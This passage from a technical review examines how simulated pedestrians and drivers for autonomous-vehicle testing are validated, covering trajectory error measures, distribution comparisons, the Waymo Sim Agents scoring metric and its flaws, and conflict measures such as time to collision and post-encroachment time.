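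A model that always crosses at 0.6 m/s ends 3 metres from the real person whether that person went or waited, and its ADE is always 1.5 metres, so it ties with the perfect model. Many researchers report the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance, which gives large errors extra weight. The half-speed model has the lower RMSE at the end of the 5 seconds, 3.0 metres against 4.2 for the perfect model.

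The model's pedestrian always crosses at half speed, which none of the real pedestrians does. An AV tested with this model would therefore never have to respond to someone who waits or someone who sets off at a normal pace.

If people are equally likely to go or wait, a perfect model and a model that always goes have the same expected average displacement error (ADE), but uneven odds break the tie. If 60% of people go, the perfect model disagrees with the real person 48% of the time, while the model that always goes disagrees only 40% of the time and so has the lower ADE. Squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes, and along a straight line ADE favours the median. Models trained on these errors learn the same bias. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) reports that fitting all of a network's predictions to a single recorded future produces averaged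 predictions that are a compromise between all the likely futures.

Yang, Johora and colleagues used a baseline pedestrian who walks straight to the destination at the desired speed and ignores everyone. In two of their three datasets, CITR and DUT, this baseline had a lower aADE and aFDE than every version of the social force model they tried. Its errors were low partly because the simulation took the destination and desired speed from the recording being tested. In DUT, however, the baseline pedestrian spent 2.6% of its trajectory inside the space occupied by a vehicle, compared with 0.9% or less for the other models. They called this overlap unacceptable and left the baseline out of the rest of the analysis.

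*Measuring What Matters* (2025) holds that simple error measures are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on motorways, but slip roads are an exception. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained three models on NGSIM and looked at drivers who changed lanes shortly before another car joined from a slip road. The model with the lowest RMSE at every horizon predicted the fewest of these lane changes at both sites. Some of these lane changes may have been unrelated to the joining car. Still, most drivers stay in their lane, so a model that nearly always predicts lane keeping will have a small average error.

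### The best of several rollouts

One answer to the half-speed problem is to run the model several times and keep only the smallest error:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{n=1,\dots,N}\ \text{ADE}_n$$

Like ADE, minADE measures path and timing together, but only for the best rollout. Six rollouts is a common number in trajectory prediction, according to *CAMNet* (2025). The smallest FDE is found separately, so it may come from a different rollout. In the crossing example with six rollouts, the perfect model misses only if all six make the wrong choice, which happens one time in 64. Its expected minADE is about 0.05 metres, while the half-speed model's stays at 1.5 metres.

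But minADE can favour a wrong model. Suppose 90% of pedestrians go and 10% wait. A model with the right proportions has an expected minADE of 0.16 metres over six rollouts, because it often misses the people who wait. A model that goes only half the time scores better, at 0.05 metres. More generally, Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that a model trained to minimise the smallest of N errors learns approximately the square root of the true probability density. If one position is really 100 times as likely as another, the model makes it only about 10 times as likely. Rare behaviour therefore becomes too common, which would put too many reckless pedestrians in an AV test.

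*MGF* (2024) argues the opposite, that choosing the best of several predictions pushes them all towards the most likely path. Thiede and Brahma's evidence is stronger because they proved their result and also checked it on simulated and real data. In either case, minADE scores only the rollout closest to the recorded trajectory, so a simulated pedestrian could walk into a wall in five of six rollouts without affecting the score.

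*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) averages the error over 20 predictions instead of taking the minimum, arguing that the minimum lets in "lucky" samples and that nobody can pick out the best prediction in advance. This is a good argument for forecasts, but for simulated road users, averaging again gives the perfect model and the half-speed one the same score. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the whole range of rollouts with the recordings, for instance through likelihoods.

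### Why longer rollouts have larger errors

In a rollout, each simulated position starts from the previous one, so early errors carry forward. A constant speed error δ produces a gap of δt after time t and an average displacement error (ADE) of δt/2. For a simulated pedestrian who walks 0.3 m/s too fast, ADE is 0.45 metres over 3 seconds and 4.5 metres over 30 seconds, although the speed error is the same. A constant error in acceleration makes the gap grow with the square of time. A decision that differs from the recorded one, such as stepping out ahead of a car instead of behind it, can open a gap of several metres at once.

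In Srinivasan and colleagues' test, the best model's RMSE was 0.57 metres at 1 second and 4.49 metres at 5 seconds. Scaling the 5-second error down in proportion to time gives 0.90 metres at 1 second, over 50% more than the measured value. The ranking of models can also change with the time horizon. Of the other two models, one had the smaller error up to 3 seconds and the other from 4 seconds onwards.

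Errors can also shrink over time. In the worked example, the simulated pedestrian arrives after 8 seconds and waits, and the real one catches up after 10. FDE falls from 2.4 metres at 8 seconds to zero at 10 seconds, when ADE is still 1.2 metres. The length adjustment does not help, because it would turn these FDEs into 1.5 metres and zero.

Larter and colleagues' junction recordings lasted 67 seconds on average. They cut each walk into sections, such as one crosswalk or one stretch of pavement, so that early deviations would not dominate the result. This reduced the average distance between simulated and recorded positions from 2.23 to 1.55 metres for the same model and junction. Both figures make the model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers searched by hand for the parameter values that best matched each pedestrian.

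Errors measured over different horizons cannot be compared, even after scaling. It is better to report the error at several fixed times, as *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* does at each second from 1 to 5, and to state the number of rollouts and what information the model took from the recording.

### Checks that need no matching trajectory

Some simulation errors can be found without a recording of the same situation. In 2017 the US Department of Transportation published a set of tests for simulated vehicles, *A Framework for Validating Traffic Simulation Models at the Vehicle Trajectory Level* (Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues). At the time, engineers mostly checked traffic simulations against totals such as 15-minute vehicle counts, which many different parameter settings can reproduce. Analysts seldom had trajectories from the road they were modelling.

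Two of the tests concern acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Drivers are comfortable with braking up to about 3.7 m/s², and a typical car can manage roughly 1 g (9.8 m/s²). Above 2 g, the vehicle must have hit something. A jerk of about 1 m/s³ is comfortable, and more than 15 m/s³ is mechanically impossible without a crash. Xyntarakis and colleagues offer most of these figures as reference values and advise comparing vehicles at similar speeds, because drivers accelerate and brake harder when moving slowly.

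Formula-based models can easily exceed the physical limits of braking. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, sets no maximum braking rate. With the published parameters, a driver travelling at 20 m/s who finds a stationary car 30 metres ahead brakes at about 37 m/s², or nearly 4 g, when 6.7 m/s² would be enough to stop in time.

Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2017), in *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models*, tried the tests on an existing simulation of I-80, one of the two NGSIM motorways. In half an hour of simulated traffic, vehicles braked 136 times at more than 2 g. An accurately instrumented test car driven on the same road never exceeded 1 g. The simulation produced no impossible jerk, probably because the team calculated jerk from accelerations averaged over a second. Braking at 3 g for a tenth of a second averages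 only 0.3 g over a second. They caution that the results are a demonstration and are weak evidence of how well a carefully calibrated simulation would do.

The root mean square of acceleration measures how much drivers speed up and slow down. Between 15 and 20 mph, it was 1.37 m/s² in both the simulation and the raw NGSIM recordings, but 0.63 m/s² for the test car. Comparing the simulation only with the recordings would have shown a match, even though measurement noise had inflated the recorded value and unrealistic driving had inflated the simulated one.

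Passing these checks shows only that the movement is physically possible. The pedestrian who always crosses at half speed would pass them all. Later work for the same department used trajectories to choose the parameters. *Trajectory Investigation for Enhanced Calibration of Microsimulation Models* aimed to fit simulations to quantities such as the spacing between vehicles.

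## Comparing the range of simulated and recorded behaviour

Average error may not reveal that a simulated pedestrian always crosses at half speed when no real pedestrian does. Counting how often people crossed at each speed would show the difference. A model of people who differ from one another should therefore match the distribution of their behaviour, meaning how often they do each thing, rather than any single trajectory.

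The ranges of simulated and recorded behaviour are hard to compare because a researcher can rerun a simulation from the same moment thousands of times, but each recorded situation happened only once. One method is to pool a quantity such as speed over all the recordings and compare it with the same quantity pooled over all the simulations. However, the pooled figures can match exactly even if simulated drivers brake hard at random moments and not when a child runs out. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, found that pooled comparisons of this kind had "limited sensitivity" in their experiments. They instead estimate, for each scene, how probable the recorded outcome was under the model.

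### Three measures

Suppose a researcher records 100 drivers approaching a junction, notes the hardest braking of each one, and then simulates 100 more.

| Hardest braking | Recorded drivers | Simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| under 2 m/s² | 50% | 70% |
| 2 to 4 m/s² | 40% | 30% |
| over 4 m/s² | 10% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where F(x) is the share of drivers whose value is x or less:

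$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{rec}}(x)-F_{\text{sim}}(x)\right|$$

At 2 m/s² the shares are 50% and 70%, and at 4 m/s² they are 90% and 100%, so D is the larger gap, 0.20. It could be a little higher with the raw values instead of three groups. The statistic is easy to explain and needs no bins, but it is insensitive to rare behaviour. If the simulated shares were 50%, 50% and 0%, D would be only 0.10, even though no simulated driver brakes hard.

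The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p is the recorded share in a bin, q the simulated share and m their average, then

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum p\,\log_2\frac{p}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum q\,\log_2\frac{q}{m}$$

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the drivers in the table, it is 0.067. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) uses it to compare the time to collision, strongest acceleration and relative speed of 1,715 simulated vehicles with the recordings. The paper also reports the histogram overlap, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. In the example, the overlap is 50% + 30% + 0% = 80%.

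The negative log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to what people did. For n recorded values x, it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q(x_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. The simulated drivers in the table never brake harder than 4 m/s², so the model gives the braking of ten recorded drivers a probability of zero, and the NLL is infinite. If one simulated driver in a hundred braked that hard (making the proportions 70%, 29% and 1%), the NLL would be 1.13, and the ten hard-braking drivers would account for about 40% of it. Even a model with exactly the recorded proportions has an NLL of 0.94 rather than zero, because it can't predict which driver will brake hard.

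### The direction of the comparison

A researcher can also measure how probable the simulated drivers' behaviour is under a distribution fitted to the recordings. This ranks models very differently from measuring how probable the recorded behaviour is under each model.

| Simulated drivers | NLL of recorded drivers under the model | NLL of simulated drivers under the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the recorded proportions | 0.94 | 0.94 |
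| seldom brake hard (70%, 29%, 1%) | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| always brake gently (100%, 0%, 0%) | infinite | 0.69 |
| recorded proportions, but one in ten brakes impossibly hard | 1.05 | infinite |

Scoring the recordings under the model reveals behaviours that the model lacks. On average, a model with the true proportions of each behaviour gets the best possible score. Scoring the simulated drivers under the recordings can reward a model that shows only the most common behaviour. Here the drivers who always brake gently score best, because real drivers brake gently most often. An AV tested among them would never meet a driver who stops abruptly in front of it.

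The reverse direction can still reveal physically impossible behaviour. In the last row, one simulated driver in ten brakes harder than any car can. This fault barely affects the score of the recordings under the model, because the model loses only a tenth of the probability it should have given to real behaviour, but scoring the simulated drivers under the recordings makes it obvious.

A Leeds study of zebra crossings scores simulated samples under the recorded distribution. This method can reward uniformity, so it needs a baseline, which comes from scoring some of the recordings under the distribution of the rest. In the example the baseline is about 0.94, and a model with a much lower score has too little variety.

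### The Waymo challenge, step by step

In its Open Sim Agents Challenge, launched in 2023, Waymo scores how likely recordings are under the simulated distribution ("sim agents" are simulated road users). According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive a map and one second of every road user's recorded movement. They then simulate the next 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for every road user present at the start, including the AV.

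Entrants simulate each scene 32 times. Each simulation, or rollout, must be joint, meaning that all the road users respond to one another in the same version of events. One model moves the AV and another moves everyone else. Both may use only what has already happened, so a developer could in principle replace the AV software and keep the traffic model. Entrants upload the finished trajectories rather than the software. In 2023 the test covered 44,520 scenes with up to 128 road users each.

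Waymo then calculates a set of features from the trajectories, such as speed and distance to the nearest other road user. For each scored road user, it pools a feature's values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 steps, which makes 2,560 values, and sorts them into a histogram. The share of values in a bin serves as the model's probability for that bin. Waymo looks up the bin that contains the recorded value at each step and reads off its probability. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

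$$S = \sum_{d} w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Here d is a feature and w its weight, a is a road user, t is a moment, k* is the bin that contains the recorded value, and V is the set of all scored pairs of road user and moment. The bracketed term is a geometric mean. Suppose a recorded car spends 4 seconds at speeds to which the model gives a probability of 0.25, and 4 seconds at speeds to which it gives 0.04. The speed score is √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10, lower than the arithmetic mean of 0.145, because a geometric mean gives more weight to moments to which the model assigned a low probability.

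A probability of zero would make a feature's score zero, so Waymo adds a small amount (0.1 in the 2023 version) to the count in every histogram bin. For collisions and departures from the road, Waymo records only whether each happened at any point in a rollout. If a car collides in 2 of 32 rollouts and the recorded car did not collide, the likelihood is about 30/32, or 0.94.

The final score is the weighted total averaged over scenes, and higher is better. Even a model that repeats the recording 32 times scores below 1. For example, if the recorded car drove at 5 m/s for 4 seconds and at 10 m/s for another 4, half of its speed values fall in each of two bins, so its speed score is 0.5. For this reason, Montali and colleagues gave 0.765 as the practical ceiling in 2023.

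The score is also an estimate from 32 samples, and it is noisier for models that seldom do what the recorded driver did. By Ahmadi and colleagues' formula, 32 rollouts of the drivers who seldom brake hard give an estimate about as precise as 17 rollouts of a perfect model.

### What changed in 2025

Waymo revises the metric from time to time, so the same trajectories get different totals under different versions. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, which preserves the results from before 5 December 2023, the next version calculated collisions and road departures more accurately. The 2025 version added a tenth feature, running a red light, and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. By then Waymo had also begun to smooth its estimates of speed and acceleration, and to treat vehicles as capsules instead of boxes when checking for collisions.

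The weights have also changed. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights. The figures in the middle column follow from the 2023 weighting, in which collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other feature.

| Feature | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.09 each | 0.05 each |
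| Distance to nearest road user | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Leaving the road | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | – | 0.05 |

A score is hard to interpret without its version. A crude baseline in which every road user keeps its last recorded speed and direction scored 0.238 in Montali and colleagues' 2023 results. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for such a baseline on the 2025 test server.

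### Scores from rules to self-play

In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) tested SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves vehicles by written rules. SUMO scored 0.653 with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the leading networks have up to 10 million. SMART, a network that predicts each road user's next small movement, scored 0.751 on the same version of the benchmark. When Liang extended the rollouts to 60 seconds, SUMO was more stable than the learned simulators, whose errors built up until cars left the road or collided. The official score does not measure this because it covers only 8 seconds.

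| Model | Kind | Metric version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | baseline | 2023 | 0.238 |
| MVTE, the 2023 winner | trained network | 2023 | 0.517 |
| Replayed recordings | practical ceiling | 2023 | 0.765 |
| SUMO | written rules | 2024 | 0.653 |
| SMART | trained network | 2024 | 0.751 |
| Constant speed and direction | baseline | 2025 | 0.3985 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | trained network | 2025 | 0.6988 |
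| SMART, retrained | trained network | 2025 | 0.7814 |
| SMART-R1 | network tuned on the score itself | 2025 | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | network that also uses laser scans | 2025 | 0.7865 |
| Self-play | trial and error, no recordings | not stated | 0.68 |
| Self-play with some human data | trial and error plus recordings | not stated | 0.725 |

In self-play, simulated drivers learn by trial and error among copies of themselves. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a total score of 0.68 for drivers trained only this way. They reached their destinations but didn't move like people, and scored only 0.22 on the four motion features. A small amount of human data raised the total to 0.725, and more data added little. The paper's scores are comparable only with one another, because it reports 0.755 for a version of SMART that scores 0.7846 under the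 2025 metric.

*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports the highest score found for 2026, 0.7865, for a network that predicts how the surrounding space will be occupied and uses that prediction to move the road users. It leads the next model, DecompGAIL, by 0.0001. This lead is too small to matter, because the same network scores 0.7746 on a different set of Waymo scenes, chosen for interaction, and that difference is about a hundred times as large as the lead. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

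Some of the recent gains come from training on the metric. Pei and colleagues used the official score as the reward when they tuned SMART into SMART-R1. Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded each rollout according to how much the score for the whole set would fall without it. The gains are small (0.0044 for SMART-R1), but a score that a model has trained on is no longer independent evidence of realism. Pei and colleagues followed the tuning with another round of training on recordings, apparently to keep the model from drifting away from real driving.

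### Mislabelled collisions

The most serious objection is that the recordings contain apparent errors. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 randomly chosen scenes from the Waymo data. The road user collided with something in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and left the road in 16.3%. Because the dataset records ordinary driving, Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. A simulated car that drives properly in such a scene gets a lower score because it doesn't collide.

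Cornelisse tested the effect with a copy of the recordings in which nobody collides or leaves the road. This copy scored 0.72, which would rank it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

The geometric mean helps explain why the penalty is so large. Suppose four road users count towards a scene's score, and a faulty label shows one of them touching a parked car, while the model never makes any of them collide. If the small amount added to each count gives the labelled collision a likelihood of 0.003, the scene's collision score is the fourth root of 0.003, or 0.23, and the faulty label lowers the total score by 0.19.

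Montali and colleagues argue that some real drivers are distracted and that a badly driven AV should have collisions in a realistic simulation, so a model that removes every collision leaves out the most dangerous real behaviour. A low collision rate also does not establish realism, since traffic that never moves has no collisions. This is a good reason to score collisions, but doing so requires recordings that contain collisions, and Montali and colleagues accept that the Waymo data have few examples of rare events.

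Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, checked the validation scenes by hand and found that about 6% contain recording errors that penalise safe models. They report that the organisers have started to recognise the problem.

The same team also tuned a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to make it safer. One method cut the collision rate from 12.4% to 8.7%, but the realism score fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The simulated cars had also become more alike, and in one scene their positions after 8 seconds bunched together. The smallest average error over the rollouts (minADE) rose from 1.32 to 2.12 metres, so this model probably did deserve to lose some points. Another method, which also held the model close to its original behaviour, cut collisions to 9.3% and raised the realism score slightly, to 0.728.

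### Timing and combinations

Waymo checks only whether a collision happened during a rollout, so the number of collisions in that rollout does not affect the score. Cornelisse started with 32 rollouts that perfectly copied error-free recordings and scored 0.82, then added artificial collisions. Adding one collision to every rollout lowered the total score to 0.57, while adding collisions at every step of a single rollout hardly changed it. A light touch also counts the same as a high-speed crash.

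Pooling the 80 steps also discards timing. A simulated driver who slows down at second 6 can have the same speed histogram as a recorded driver who slowed down at second 2. Montali and colleagues chose this deliberately so that a model would not have to repeat each action at exactly the recorded moment, and Ahmadi and colleagues defend it as "crucial flexibility". The defence is convincing for a driver on an empty road, where slowing down a little later is just as human. It is weaker when the driver is reacting to somebody, because braking four seconds late for a pedestrian is not equivalent to braking on time. The collision and distance scores will catch the worst cases, but they will miss late reactions that end safely.

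Each feature also has its own histogram, so the comparison can miss unrealistic combinations of features. Suppose real drivers travel equally often at low and high speed, and leave 10 metres at low speed and 40 metres at high speed. A model that reverses these distances would produce the same histograms of speed and distance. Time to collision partly addresses this because it depends on both distance and speed, but since 2025 it has applied only to vehicles. It also does little to detect a driver who follows far too closely at the same speed as the car ahead.

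Montali and colleagues scored the features separately because a full joint comparison would need too much data. With 20 bins each, the seven features that are not yes-or-no would need 20⁷ cells, or 1.28 billion, but there are only 2,560 simulated values to fill them. A table of speed against distance would have 400 cells, so checking a few important pairs looks feasible. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the metric, pointing out that a model can score well on interaction only if its predictions are consistent across everyone in the scene. The metric does require this consistency for distances and collisions between road users, but it does not test how one person's speed, distance and timing fit together.

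### One total for many faults

Two models with similar totals can fail in different ways. The collision and road-departure scores contribute 0.48, or 61%, of SMART-R1's total of 0.7858. SMART-R1 scores 0.97 for collisions and 0.39 for distance to the nearest road user, though even a perfect copy would score below 1 on distance. In the self-play comparison, SMART had the best total despite a worse collision rate than the self-play drivers.

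In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added rules that steer a network away from moves likely to cause a collision or a traffic violation. The collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the overall score worsened from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Because the official metric covers only selected road users in each scene, they also measured collisions, road departures and traffic violations for all moving road users.

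Waymo publishes the score for each feature, so readers can check for faults that don't show in the total. Researchers who report a total score should also give the feature scores, the metric version, the scenes, and the score that replayed recordings get on the same scenes. Cornelisse recommends the replay score as a yardstick because the highest possible score is otherwise unclear. The bottom of the scale is just as easy to misjudge, since a driver who moved at random scored 0.454 on the same error-free recordings that gave a ceiling of 0.82.

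Cornelisse would also remove collisions and road departures from the total and treat them as faults that a model of ordinary driving must not have. For AV testing, it also makes sense to report them separately, but not to forbid them, because AV developers need simulated road users who make mistakes about as often as real people do.

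## Measuring gaps, safety margins and who goes first

A simulated pedestrian can walk at a realistic speed along a realistic path and still step out in front of a car that a real pedestrian would have let pass. To find such faults, researchers measure road users in pairs, comparing how close the two come, how much time separates them and who goes first.

### Seven measures of one encounter

Suppose a car is approaching a zebra crossing at 10 m/s (36 km/h). When its front bumper is 30 metres away, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks across at 1.5 m/s. The car is 1.8 metres wide and keeps to the middle of a 3-metre lane, so the pedestrian enters its path after 0.4 seconds and leaves it after 1.6 seconds. The driver does not slow down, so the car reaches the crossing after 3 seconds. The figures here treat the pedestrian as a point.

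| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | time until the two collide if both keep their speed and direction | none, because the car would miss |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | time between one leaving the shared area and the other reaching it | 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 s |
| Projected PET | difference between their predicted arrival times at the crossing point | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 s |
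| Minimum distance | shortest distance between them at any moment | about 2.1 m |
| Accepted gap | time until the next car arrives when the pedestrian sets off | 3 s |
| Yielding rate | share of drivers who give way, among those who could | this driver counts as a "no" |
| Order of passing | who goes first | the pedestrian |

PET and projected PET differ by 0.6 seconds here, although nobody changed speed. PET is measured from the moment the pedestrian clears the far edge of the car's path, while projected PET uses the middle of that path.

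### Where time to collision fails

At any moment, TTC is the shortest time s after which the two outlines would touch if both road users kept their present velocities:

$$\text{TTC} = \min\left\{s \ge 0 : d\left(\vec p_1 + s\vec v_1,\ \vec p_2 + s\vec v_2\right) = 0\right\}$$

Here d is the distance between the outlines. If the outlines would never touch, TTC is infinite. For one car following another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 15 m/s, has a TTC of 6 seconds. The measure goes back to Hayward in 1972, according to *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022).

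The short formula works only when both cars travel along the same line. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, each travelling at 10 m/s and 20 metres from the point where their paths cross. They will collide in about 2 seconds, but the difference between their speeds is zero, so the short formula gives an infinite TTC. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) includes this formula in a study of junctions, although it takes its TTC values from SUMO's calculation.

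The general definition gives the right answer for these two cars, but it is unstable when paths cross. If the pedestrian in the table walked at 0.81 m/s, they would clear the car's path 0.04 seconds before the car arrived, and the TTC at the kerb would be infinite, whereas at 0.79 m/s it would be 3 seconds. A tiny error in the recorded walking speed can therefore hide a conflict. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, judges TTC far less valid at junctions than in car-following.

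Time-to-collision (TTC) misses tailgaters who match the speed of the car ahead, so researchers often pair it with the time gap, the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed.

TTC also doesn't measure how hard the driver must brake. A driver closing at 20 m/s from 40 metres and one closing at 5 m/s from 10 metres both have a TTC of 2 seconds. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the first needs to brake at 5 m/s² and the second at only 1.25 m/s². *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses required braking to grade the cut-ins in its AV tests. It classes a cut-in as high-risk if avoiding a crash takes braking as hard as the most extreme 1% by human drivers in recorded cut-ins. For heavy vehicles, *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane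 roads* (2026) favours a measure that compares the required braking with what the truck can manage.

Researchers also disagree about how low a TTC must be to count as a conflict. The study of junctions used 4 seconds, whereas *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022) used 3 seconds for a slight conflict and 1.5 for a severe one. Comparing the whole distribution of lowest TTCs across encounters avoids having to choose a threshold.

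### Post-encroachment time, measured and projected

If road user 1 goes first, then

$$\text{PET} = t_2^{\text{enter}} - t_1^{\text{leave}}$$

Post-encroachment time (PET) is well suited to recordings because it requires no prediction. It depends on the vehicles' outlines, and *Modelling the Relationship Between Post Encroachment Time and Signal Timings* (2022) calculates it from the boxes around vehicles instead of their centres. In its drone video of traffic, 717 pairs of vehicles had a PET under 1 second and 7,345 had one under 5 seconds, so the number of conflicts depends heavily on the threshold.

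Post-encroachment time (PET) is defined only when both road users pass through the same area, so a pedestrian who steps forward, sees the car and retreats has no PET. For pedestrians who let the vehicle pass, *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) instead uses the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the approach. But its TTC formula divides the pedestrian's distance from the vehicle's path by walking speed, which gives the time to reach the path whether or not the vehicle would be there.

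PET can also make an emergency look safe. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is only 10 metres away, the driver has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. The driver then waits, pulls away and crosses the pedestrian's path several seconds later, so the PET is long. *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* (2022) notes that both TTC and PET can miss evasive braking, while measures of braking alone can indicate conflicts that never existed. It is safer to use both kinds of measure.

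Projected PET can be calculated at every moment of an approach:

$$\text{PET}_{\text{proj}} = \frac{d_{\text{car}}}{v_{\text{car}}} - \frac{d_{\text{ped}}}{v_{\text{ped}}}$$

The distances are measured to the point where the paths cross. A positive value means that the pedestrian is on course to go first. *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections* (2024) developed a version of this measure to warn of conflicts before they happen.

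The formula fails when a car stops to give way, because its speed is zero and its predicted arrival time is infinite. The most cooperative drivers therefore produce the most extreme values. Predictions made early in an approach are also unreliable. The review of criticality measures describes a remedy, which is to multiply the difference by the sum of the two arrival times, with lower scores meaning more danger. A one-second difference then scores 5 if the arrivals are 2 and 3 seconds away, and 19 if they are 9 and 10 seconds away.

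### Distance, accepted gaps and giving way

Minimum distance is easy to calculate but hard to interpret because it ignores speed. A one-metre gap between a pedestrian and a car is normal in a car park but alarming at 50 km/h. Distances between centres are even harder to interpret for long vehicles, because the middle of a bus can be 6 metres from a pedestrian touching its front.

Accepted gaps depend on the gaps that traffic offers. On a street where cars come 10 seconds apart, both bold and timid pedestrians accept 10-second gaps, and a model of either would match the recording. Researchers therefore also need the rejected gaps to work out how often people accept a gap of a given size.

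The yielding rate depends on which drivers are counted as able to stop. Suppose 30 of 40 drivers stopped for a waiting pedestrian, a rate of 75%. If 8 of the 10 who drove on were too close to stop, the rate among drivers who could stop was 30 out of 32, or 94%. A simulated driver who yields 75% of the time when able to stop would then yield much less often than the real drivers.

A model can match the recorded number of encounters in which pedestrians go first and still get the order wrong in every encounter. If pedestrians go first in 15 of 30 recorded encounters, for example, the model could have them go first in only the other 15. Validation therefore has to compare who goes first encounter by encounter, or at least among encounters that started alike.

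### The same manoeuvre, carried out the same way

If a simulated driver never changes lane, its gap at a lane change cannot be compared with the recorded one. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, therefore check a model in two stages. In the tactical stage, they check whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as people, such as changing lane or staying behind the car ahead. In the operational stage, they set aside runs with crashes or other behaviour absent from the recordings, and compare how the model and people carry out each remaining manoeuvre. A single error figure can miss tactical failures. For example, a simulated car that crashes by drifting a metre sideways into its neighbour has only a small displacement error.

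They tried the method on a driver model from one of the first AV controllers designed to predict how nearby drivers would respond to it. The simulated driver chooses the movement with the highest reward, which depends on speed, lane position, staying on the road and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates from a recording how much each of these mattered to the human driver.

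The team took all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the highD recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward does not include that rule. They fitted the model to each lane change separately, which failed in 2,302 cases. They then simulated the other 3,279 drivers in the same situations used for fitting, giving each one perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

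Only 40.2% changed lane as the human had. Another 18.1% stayed behind the car in front, 26.7% crashed and 15.0% left the road.

For the operational stage, the team plotted the time gap against the inverse of time to collision (1/TTC), which passes smoothly through zero when two cars reach the same speed, while TTC jumps to infinity. At the moment of changing lane, 1/TTC averaged 0.47 per second for the simulated drivers and 0.19 for the real ones, equivalent to TTCs of about 2 and 5 seconds. The simulated drivers' time gap averaged 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the real drivers. Simulated drivers who stayed in lane tended to tailgate, while human followers let the distance vary around a preferred gap.

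Many of the crashes happened because the reward penalised being near another car, whatever the relative speed. When a human moved into a lane with a car nearby, the fitting procedure could account for it only by giving that driver a very small penalty for being close to others. The simulated driver then stayed in lane and ran into the car ahead.

Part of the tactical mismatch is weak evidence against the model. Siebinga and colleagues chose situations in which a human had changed lane, and even a perfect model of drivers in general would sometimes have stayed in its lane. The crashes or road departures in 41.7% of the runs still count against the model. The simulated drivers also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so a version that planned further ahead might do better.

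### What a low average error can hide

Srinivasan and colleagues made a similar check on the three models they had trained on NGSIM. For each car joining from a slip road and each car already in the nearest motorway lane, they calculated the joining car's lead, which is a projected PET for merging:

$$T = \frac{d_{\text{motorway}}}{v_{\text{motorway}}} - \frac{d_{\text{joining}}}{v_{\text{joining}}}$$

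A joining car 40 metres from the merging point at 20 m/s has a lead of 1 second over a motorway car 75 metres from that point at 25 m/s.

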